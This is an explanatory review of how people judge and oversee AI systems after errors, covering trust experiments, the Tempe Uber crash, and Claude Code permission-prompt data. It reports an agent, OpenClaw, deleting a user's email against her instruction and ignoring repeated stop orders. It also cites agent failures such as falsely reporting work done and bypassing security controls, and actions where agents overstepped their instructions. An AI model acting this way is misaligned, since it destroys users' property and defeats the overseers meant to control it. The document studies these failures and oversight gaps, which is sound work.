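Many AI systems report their confidence, which gives people another way to judge a failure. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's statement about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants then judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally common, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence was too high in one group, too low in another, about right in a third, and higher when it was wrong in the fourth.

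People learned quickly. With the overconfident AI, they judged 55% of its answers correctly in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. To explain how, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which a person converts the AI's reported confidence *c* into a perceived chance *v* that it is right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust in the AI and *w* is how much attention they pay to its confidence. After each answer, *b* changes by a learning rate times the surprise, which is 1 − *v* if the AI was right and −*v* if it was wrong. The change in *w* also depends on how confident the AI was. *b* and *w* each have separate learning rates for right and wrong answers.

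With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust (*b*) was 0.46 when the AI was wrong and 0.29 when it was right. A person with *b* at 0.62, about where this group began, and *w* at 0.6 would think that an answer the AI gives with 90% confidence has an 87% chance of being right. A wrong answer would then lower *b* by 0.40, while a right one would raise it by only 0.04. Most of that difference arises because the person expected a right answer and so finds a mistake more surprising. The learning rates differ only by a factor of 1.6. Right answers also teach the person to take high confidence more seriously (the learning rate for *w* was 0.55 after right answers and 0.05 after wrong ones). With the changes to both *b* and *w* included, the perceived chance that another answer given with 90% confidence is right falls from 87% to 79% after a mistake and rises to 91% after a success.

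With the underconfident AI the pattern reversed, and baseline trust changed faster after right answers (a rate of 0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14). People seem to learn most from whichever outcome shows that the AI's confidence is off, rather than always learning more from failures. In the group whose AI was more confident when wrong, 44% failed to learn how its confidence related to its accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

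This is encouraging for oversight, but the participants saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials. If a system is confident and right 999 times in 1,000, an overseer has almost no errors to learn from when correcting for its confidence.

### The same record from a machine, a person and a die

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, made a comparison missing from the 2015 experiments. They showed 900 people, of whom they analysed 810, the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures. They told one group that the sequences were an AI's predictions of share prices, another that they were a person's, and a third that they came from rolling dice against a fixed but unknown threshold. For each sequence, participants chose whether to count on the next outcome being a success, a choice that depends almost entirely on what the person believes.

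People relied on the AI or the human forecaster a little over 20% of the time when most of the eight outcomes were failures, and about 80% of the time when most were successes. The shift was slightly larger for the human than for the AI, but this difference appeared only in a regression, not in a simple comparison of the groups. For dice, the shift was smaller, from about 40% to 65%, even though a record of successes is evidence about an unknown threshold just as it is about a forecaster. These results don't suggest that people treat a machine's failures as more revealing than a person's.

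Some sequences contained the same outcomes in reverse order, with the run of successes at the end instead of the beginning. People who believe in a "hot hand" expect such a run to continue. With dice, a late run of successes instead made participants less likely to count on another success. Order hardly mattered for the AI and the human, and the small effect for the AI was also the opposite of a hot hand. These results seem to count against the idea that overseers give recent results extra weight, but they may not apply to an overseer who approves tasks one by one and has to remember earlier results. Participants saw all eight outcomes on one screen, where early results were as easy to see as late ones.

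At the end of the study, Herold and colleagues told participants how well they had done and let them choose between an AI and a human forecaster for a final round. By design, some had done well and some badly. Among those who had been judging an AI, 65% stayed with AI after good feedback and 47% after bad. Among those who had been judging people, 25% stayed with a human after good feedback and 12% after bad. Bad feedback did not turn people away from AI significantly more than from humans, and most of those who had started with a human switched to AI. These results give little support to the idea that people generally reject AI after it disappoints them, though the test is indirect because the feedback was about participants' own guesses, not the forecaster's accuracy.

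### Errors that people would not make

The same failure can seem harmless or alarming depending on what the observer thinks it reveals. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI much as they would a pupil. A pupil who can't add two fractions probably can't do harder mathematics either, so failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability. Solving a hard problem is likewise strong evidence of high ability. This reasoning goes wrong if the problems that are hard for people aren't the ones that are hard for the AI.

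One study used 414 mathematics problems from international school tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and its success had almost no relation to how hard people found them. On average, participants gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones.

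Dreyfuss and Raux then showed each participant how ChatGPT had done on one problem and asked them again to estimate how it would do on a different, difficult one. In their regression, a failure on an easy problem lowered people's estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised them by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one.

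In a field experiment, researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They paired real answers that other parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, which is a mistake a person could make, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Beliefs about the chatbot's performance fell 80% further after the unreasonable answers, and trust fell 75% further. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen unreasonable answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other parents. Because the paired answers were equally unhelpful, the experiment comes closer than most to separating the effect of how unreasonable a mistake looks from the effect of how much it matters.

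If overseers judge severe failures this way, they could overreact to a ridiculous but harmless error and excuse a disastrous one because a competent person might have made it too. The experiment didn't test this, since none of its answers did serious harm.

Judging ability on a single scale also pushes people towards using an AI for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people a choice between an AI and human solvers for easy problems and for hard ones. The AI solved 66% of each kind, while humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, so the best plan was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. After 60 rounds of practice with feedback, 34% of those who had worked with an AI that had a name and a human-like manner chose it for everything, compared with 15% of those who had worked with an AI presented as a black box. In the first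 group, 55% found the best plan, compared with 73% in the second.

People also generalise from an AI's performance on one subject to its performance on others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of such generalisations across 79 tasks, and found them consistent enough to predict. But the models did not always behave as people expected, and when mistakes were especially harmful, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. To see how this might happen, suppose a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. A model is then worth using only on questions it gets right more than 90% of the time. People who see impressive answers from a model will believe that many more questions meet that standard, including some it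 will get wrong. They have less reason to take that risk with a weaker model that fails in ways they expect.

### More errors, lower bids

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether an AI tool's mistakes on easy tasks affect reliance and did not find an effect. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were all on the simplest diagrams for some participants and all on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them $0.50.

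| Error rate seen | Average bid | Value of the chance at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is the reward multiplied by the success rate participants had just seen. That is what the chance would be worth to someone who expected the rate to continue and didn't mind risk. Such a person's bids would have fallen by 20 cents from the top row to the bottom, but participants' bids fell by 6 cents. This resembles the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues measured, although there are other explanations. For example, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and anyone who doubted their ability to do that had a reason to bid low even for a tool that never failed.

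People who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen failures on complex ones bid $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the simple failures lowered people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be more than the complex failures did. The result therefore doesn't flatly contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, whose clearest findings about difficulty concern beliefs, and who also found a smaller effect for failures than for successes. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the important factor is how clearly people can see where a tool fails. In their experiment, the failures were always at one end of the scale, which made an odd pattern easy to learn.

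### First impressions

If early results shape how an overseer judges a system later, the first few tasks could matter more than the next few hundred. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven further tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

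The first three made no meaningful difference. People in the two groups were about equally accurate afterwards, and equally likely to accept a wrong figure or reject a right one. These rates reflect both reliance and checking, because someone may accept a wrong figure out of trust or because they didn't read the table properly.

The result conflicts with two others. Beck and colleagues cite work by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. The engineering students in the spacecraft simulator checked more carefully for the rest of the session after one early wrong diagnosis. One possible reason is that participants in the emissions task had to find the errors themselves. They caught 82% of the misspelt or invented figures but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what to count, so some people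 may have seen three wrong figures and still formed a good impression of the system. The task also made people check every figure against a table on the same screen, and an overseer who can check each output directly has less need for a general opinion of the system.

People's prior attitudes to AI mattered more. Beck and colleagues had surveyed some participants' attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view later let more wrong figures through, and attitude predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Biswas and colleagues found that each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation raised people's first estimate of the AI's accuracy by about 8 points. Such a difference in initial beliefs can persist after people have seen a few of the AI's results.

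### How far frequent errors can stand in for rare ones

These experiments provide a good deal of evidence about how people respond to errors they see often, but little about how they respond to rare and severe failures.

| Experiment | Share of errors | What an error could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, student predictions | about 82% outside the paid range | $1 |
| Biswas and colleagues | 10%, 40% or 70% | part of a bonus of up to £3 |
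| Li and Steyvers | 50% | 1 cent |
| Herold and colleagues | 25% to 75% | £0.75 at most |
| Anthis and colleagues | 10%, 30% or 50% | $0.50 at most |
| Beck and colleagues | 40% or 70% | for half the participants, a chance of £0.75 |

The lowest error rate in the table is 10%, a hundred times System B's, and no single error cost anyone more than a few dollars. Errors did vary in size in the 2015 experiments. When people predicted airline traffic, their bonus shrank by 15 cents for every rank by which the forecast was off. But the worst forecast could cost them only the $1 bonus, and the researchers didn't vary the size of errors separately from their frequency.

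To separate the two, an experimenter could vary whether an assistant fails on 10% or 1% of tasks and whether each failure costs 10 cents or $1. Frequent cheap failures and rare expensive ones would both have an expected loss of 1 cent per task, so any difference in trust or reliance between those two groups would show which record people find more reassuring. Each participant would need several hundred trials, because at a 1% failure rate more than a third of people would see no failure in the first hundred.

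The existing models are also of little use when extended to rare failures. Suppose an overseer started with a Beta(1, 1) prior and has seen 300 clean tasks, so their estimated failure rate is 0.33%. If the system then fails, a rational observer would double the estimate to 0.66%, and one who updates at half speed would raise it to about 0.5%. The learning rule of Li and Steyvers, with its rate of 0.46 for mistakes and no information from the AI's confidence, also gives about 0.5%. Like the trust model fitted to drone operators, the half-speed update and the Li and Steyvers rule don't account for how much harm the failure did, so under either one the overseer would carry on almost as before even if the system had just deleted a database.

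## Two accidents after uneventful trials: a test car in Tempe and an emptied inbox

Researchers cannot let participants oversee a system that might kill someone, so much of the evidence about rare, severe failures comes from accidents. A test-car crash in Arizona in 2018 and the loss of a researcher's email in 2026 both followed long runs of good results. Cameras, logs and messages recorded what the two overseers did, but provide much less evidence of what they believed.

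### The last run in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. The operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on sensor data, video and phone records.

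The operator had completed the 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Over 18 months, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents across all its test cities while its software was driving. In 33 of them, another vehicle ran into the test car. The test car hit something in only two: a bent bollard, and a parked car that an operator struck while swerving to avoid oncoming traffic.

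Seventy-three clean runs put an upper bound of about 4% on the chance of failure per run. If the car would have killed someone in one run in 50,000, 99.9% of operators would have seen no deaths in 73 runs. The runs were also made with a person ready to intervene, and until the autumn of 2017 with two people on board, so the record can't show how safe the car was when nobody was watching.

On the night of the crash, the operator spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. At the 45 mph limit, a car covers a third of a mile in that time. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

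| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay out of the car's path | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
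| 1.5 | Reclassified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second pause | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Lost control of the car to the operator | Began to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also not enabled it to predict, when it first detected a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, that the person would cross there.

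Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the software waited for the hazard to clear or the operator to act. If the hardest braking it allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software slowed the car only gradually. It didn't warn the operator when the pause began. But 19 minutes earlier, it had alerted her that it was handing back control, and three seconds later she took over. She may have come to expect a warning when something went wrong, although her training had covered the system's limits.

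The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react in time to prevent the crash. The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

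### An employer that seldom looked

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency with automation. It cited the simulated-cockpit experiments among its evidence. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

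According to the website Visual Expert, this ordering is surprising because the NTSB itself accepts that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation. The objection has some force, since a company should expect failures if it gives people a job most of them will do badly. But the operator chose to stream a show against company rules, whereas the people in the cockpit experiments were attending to other tasks that the experimenters had assigned.

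Uber also oversaw its operators, and its record of their behavior was misleading. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule through these reviews. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The operator in the crash had no reprimands and had earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever checked her video, so her lack of reprimands was little evidence of how she behaved in the car.

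About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The NTSB points out that the second person was an extra pair of eyes and reminded the driver of the job. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that chimes and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

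### A real inbox after a toy one

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent that could carry out commands on her accounts, to go through her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent began deleting mail without asking.

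Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was too large. The failure she describes would have happened in these steps:

1. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context. An agent's context has to hold the user's instructions, the emails it has read and the results of its own commands.
2. The toy inbox was small enough to fit, so the instruction to wait remained in the text the model was working from.
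3. The real inbox filled the context. OpenClaw then condensed the earlier text into a shorter version to make room, a step called compaction.
4. The condensed version left out the instruction to wait. The model still had the job of clearing the inbox, but no longer had the condition attached to it.
5. The condition existed only as text. The agent already had the technical ability to delete mail, so nothing else stood in its way.

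Yue noticed quickly. A screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing and told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It carried on, so she ran to the computer to stop it there. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the commands in the screenshot target mail from before 15 February that was not on a list to keep, so some of the inbox may have survived. Compaction doesn't fully explain the episode, because Yue's orders to stop were new messages, and losing an old instruction would not by itself make an agent ignore them.

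The two overseers made different mistakes. In Tempe, the operator stopped watching on a road she knew, and more attention would probably have saved a life. Yue caught the agent within minutes, and watching more closely would have saved only some of the mail. Her mistake came earlier, when she took the agent's good record on a small inbox as evidence of how it would handle a large one.

### Tests that never reach the trigger

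Suppose an agent can fail severely only when its context fills up. Let *t* be the share of tasks in which that happens, and *q* the chance that the agent then loses its instruction. The failure rate per task is *tq*, and the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *tq*)^*n*.

In a toy inbox, *t* is zero, so the chance of a clean record is 100% whether *q* is 0.1% or 90%. A rational observer's estimate of *q* is therefore the same after 300 clean tests as before the first. The usual upper bound of 1% after 300 tests is still correct, but only for toy inboxes. In an inbox that always fills the context, *t* is 1 and the failure rate is *q*, so the tests provide no evidence about it.

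Only the tests in which the trigger occurs count towards a bound on *q*. The table assumes that none of the tests failed.

| Clean tests | Tests in which the context filled up | Upper bound on *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 100% |
| 300 | 3 | 63% |
| 300 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 30 | 9.5% |

Thirty tests on an overfull inbox are therefore far more informative than 300 on a small one. An overseer who has never heard of compaction could still get this benefit by testing the agent on a full copy of the real inbox, where deletions do no harm. The copy would reproduce triggers nobody had thought of, provided they depend on the inbox and not on something else that differs in real use.

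Tempe was a less extreme case of the same problem. Operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it with motorised dummies, so the record covered that hazard. But a crash also required an operator who was looking away. Suppose the software mishandles a hazard once in 1,000 runs, and an attentive operator always prevents a crash. An operator who looks away 3% of the time will crash about once in 33,000 runs, and one who looks away 34% of the time about once in 3,000. A fleet record that came mostly from attentive operators would make the car seem about eleven times safer than it was with a distracted operator.

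### Harmless outcomes read as successes

The operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the first lap, and nothing happened. If someone had been crossing, that might have been fatal. An event that causes no harm only because of luck is called a near miss. An overseer could conclude from it either that the system coped or that the danger was real.

People often take reassurance from a near miss. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

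Further experiments tested people's choices. In one, everyone received the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across these experiments, people with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling of risk comes from quick associations, while the estimate comes from applying rules. If so, asking overseers to estimate an AI's failure rate could miss the effect, because their estimates would stay the same while they relied on the AI more.

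Some reassurance after a near miss is rational, since surviving a hazard is weak evidence that such hazards are survivable. But near misses also contain information that a clean record lacks. Suppose an overseer sees three near misses in 300 tasks and judges that each had about a 1 in 10 chance of ending in a severe failure. The overseer can then estimate the rate of severe failure as 3/300 × 1/10, or 0.1%, which is System B's true rate. An overseer who counts all three as successes has a record of 300 clean tasks and can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%.

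Experts may be prone to this too. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes later research in which both the general public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters chose less insurance after a near miss. They were also less willing to evacuate before a possible hurricane if they had previously escaped harm by chance. Lucky guesses can have a similar effect. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, people who had guessed more coin tosses correctly made riskier bets on their next guesses.

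The effect of a near miss seems to depend on how people interpret it. People took more risks when they saw near misses as disasters that did not occur, according to *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), as quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015). Someone who sees the same event as a disaster that almost happened might become more careful. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* surveyed agricultural students in Ireland, 106 of whom had had a close call in the past year. The share of these 106 who perceived a high risk of injury ranged from 78% for livestock to 91% for general risks to themselves. Some of them may work on more dangerous farms, so the survey can't show that the close calls made them warier. But a student who has just dodged a bull can hardly miss the danger,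 while an operator who looks up to an empty road may not realise that there was any.

### Failures that people have lived through

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found that even recognised failures can seem milder to people who have experienced them. They sorted Reddit complaints about AI agents into 23 kinds of failure, such as reporting work the agent never did or bypassing a security control, then asked 73 experienced users to rate five kinds each. For each kind, participants read a description and a short scenario, said whether they had experienced it, and rated from 1 to 5 its severity, how easy it is to notice and their willingness to delegate again.

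The table shows how the other ratings differed from those of people who had experienced the failure.

| Experience of the failure | Ratings | Severity | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had experienced it | 187 | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Had not, but found it plausible | 114 | +0.60 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| Found it implausible | 64 | +0.84 | −0.34 | −0.98 |

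All these differences were statistically significant except the −0.34. The severity ratings measure the part of a reliability belief that concerns how bad a failure would be. Willingness to delegate is a stated intention to rely on the agent, and the study did not observe actual reliance or monitoring.

Mittal and colleagues compare the result to the description-experience gap, but the two are only loosely similar. In the button experiments, people often took the gamble because they had never seen the large loss. Here, the people who had experienced the failure were less worried than the others.

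Living through a failure may make it seem less serious, since people who have coped with a failure once know that they can. Fear may also fade with repetition, as *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* suggests. Only 8 of its 159 participants walked to the edge of a virtual plank above a drop on their first attempt, compared with 29 of 30 when the plank appeared to lie on the ground. Those facing the drop took more risk as the trials went on.

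But the correlation could arise without any such effect. The analysis allowed for differences between participants and between kinds of failure, but not for differences between failures of the same kind. One person's agent may have exceeded its task by tidying a file, while another person may have only imagined an agent deleting a database. People who had experienced a kind of failure may have rated it with their own mild case in mind. They could also report only the failures they had noticed, and a failure noticed early usually does less damage. Selection could matter too, because the study recruited people who delegate to agents often, and anyone who had given up on agents after a disaster was unlikely to take part.

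The lower ratings might be accurate. One participant whose agent had exceeded its task inspected and discarded the changes, redid the fix by hand, and called the failure only slightly serious. People who had experienced a failure also proposed more practical remedies, such as clearer instructions and manual checks, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to expose randomly chosen users to the same failure and compare their ratings with those of users who had only read about it.

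The study has the least data on the failures that participants rated most severe, security circumvention (4.24) and the exposure of sensitive information (4.14). Only 5 of 17 raters had experienced security circumvention, and only 1 of 14 had experienced an exposure of sensitive information, so the study offers almost no evidence of how people judge a leak after experiencing one.

Before reading any scenarios, participants had described a time when an agent failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. Once they saw scenarios, participants between them recognised all 23 from their own experience. The starkest case was excessive flattery or apology, which 13 of 16 raters had experienced but nobody had mentioned. How often participants recalled a kind of failure did not correlate with how many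 said they had experienced it.

Some of this gap would appear even if people remembered perfectly, because each person was asked for only one occasion. If 36 people each named one failure at random from 23 equally common kinds, they would cover about 18 kinds, so covering 14 isn't clear evidence of forgetting. People shown a scenario may also claim an experience that only roughly fits it. Still, a manager who asks a team whether anything has gone wrong with an agent will probably hear about far fewer failures than one who asks about specific failures in turn.

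### What an accident can prove about a belief

One accident is enough to show that knowing a system can fail does not guarantee caution. Yue works on AI safety, and the Tempe operator had completed at least three weeks of training that covered pedestrians stepping into the road. The NTSB ruled out the operator's lack of knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash.

We can't tell from an accident how common the mistake behind it is, because such mistakes come to public attention only when they do harm. Nobody knows how many of Uber's 50,000 runs had an operator looking at a phone, or how many people have moved an agent from a test inbox to a real one without trouble. The NTSB's analysis of the Tempe operator's glances covers only the trip that ended in the crash. Without the same data from her earlier runs, we can't tell whether her attention declined as her good record grew or had always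 been poor.

The operator's inattention is consistent with several beliefs about the car. She may have thought it would never hit anyone, that it would warn her first, or that she could look up in time. She could also have judged the risk correctly and been bored. These explanations call for different remedies, but the video would look the same in each case.

People's accounts after an accident are unreliable. The operator told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and was attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but video and data from the phone and tablet contradicted her. Yue had less reason to mislead anyone and called her error a "rookie mistake", but she wrote that after she knew the outcome. It would have been better to ask her, before she connected the real inbox, how likely she thought the agent was to delete something without permission.

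## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Coding agents provide far more data on overseers than accidents do, because they ask users for permission many times a day and developers can count the answers. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's counts mostly measure reliance, because they record what users let the agent do but not what users believed about it or how closely they read its requests.

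### A record made of harmless requests

In March 2026, Claude Code's default settings required the user's approval for every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The program shows the user the action the agent has picked and waits for an answer. Users who tire of this can write rules that always allow certain commands, or turn off all prompts. Since March they have also been able to use auto mode, in which a second AI model checks risky actions in the user's place.

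Almost all permission requests are harmless, so nearly every approval adds another success to the agent's track record. The record grows quickly because users face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If a user answers 100 prompts a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the user has about a 61% chance of getting through a five-day week without seeing a dangerous one.

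The user of a coding agent can judge the next action by reading the command, while a passenger in a driverless car has to rely on the car's record. The agent's record mainly affects whether the user bothers to read the command. If each command takes ten seconds to read, finding one dangerous command in 1,000 takes nearly three hours. That is worth the time if the command would have wiped a company's database, but not if it would have deleted a scratch file.

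### What users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took it as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The drop in refusals from 7% to 3% may reflect a better agent, users who stopped reading the prompts, or differences in the people and tasks measured.

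A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only those will approve 99.9%. Real users refused about 30 in 1,000, and many of those refusals probably had nothing to do with danger. To find out whether people read the prompts, someone has to check how they respond to a dangerous request.

Users treat plans quite differently. Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently do object to some requests. But they may reject a plan only because they want the job done another way, so the figure doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans. Reading a plan is also useful far more often than reading a routine command, because a plan sets the direction of a whole task and often contains something worth changing.

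Many users have stopped answering some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Each of these choices covers a whole class of future actions, so a user who makes one because a few hundred commands were harmless is also relying on that record for commands unlike any they have seen.

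### One dangerous command

In a controlled study, Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, would catch a bad request. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

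The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed. If every command had needed to pass both checks, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%. People who review like these testers would therefore add little as a second check on auto mode.

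The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

### Why the testers said yes

The fall from 17% to 5% would be expected if a growing record made people believe the agent was safe. Yet even early in a session, before the agent had built up much of a record, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so at most 12 percentage points of the later failure rate can be due to anything that built up during the session. The testers may have arrived with good impressions of coding agents from elsewhere, but they were not asked about their beliefs.

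Some testers may not have recognised that the command was dangerous. Shell commands are terse, and one that is clearly dangerous to a security researcher may look ordinary to someone else. This could explain many of the early approvals, but not the decline, since people don't lose the ability to read a command over 50 prompts. Showing testers the same commands in isolation and asking which were dangerous would show how many they could recognise.

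Low stakes could also explain the early approvals. Testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Approving everything to finish the job is fairly sensible then, and the habit may not carry over to their own work. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made testers more careful, or more eager to finish. A bonus for catching bad commands would have given them a reason to check them.

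Fatigue predicts a decline, as does a growing belief that the agent is safe. So does the prevalence effect, because testers learn during a session that bad requests are rare. The design can't separate these three explanations, because every tester saw a long series of harmless prompts and a single dangerous one. Three changes to the experiment would help:

- A rest halfway through should relieve fatigue, but leave beliefs about the agent as they were.
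- Replacing the agent with an unfamiliar one should weaken the effect of its record, but do nothing for a tired tester.
- Planting several dangerous commands in some sessions would show how much rarity matters, although testers who noticed them would also lose faith in the agent.

The decline may partly reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts when the command appeared may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and they might have missed it at any point.

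The study gives good evidence that this kind of review catches little, and moderate evidence that it catches less later on. It doesn't show that testers trusted the agent too much, because a tester who thought the agent was dangerous but had stopped reading would have produced the same data.

### Anthropic's case for an automated check

Anthropic published these results while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most of its individual and team subscribers. The company had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, and it says that auto mode users among its business customers ship about 25% more code changes. This doesn't make the 13.6% wrong, but the study compared auto mode with paid testers who had nothing at stake, which is an easy standard to beat. It also used clearly dangerous commands, which are probably the easiest for an automated check to recognise.

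In March, Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions from employees' sessions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The check missed 17% of them, but with so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check classed the action as dangerous but wrongly counted the user as having consented to it. Some of the 52 actions were in the set because an employee had refused them. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

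Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It used a model to grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A 7 meant damage like deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

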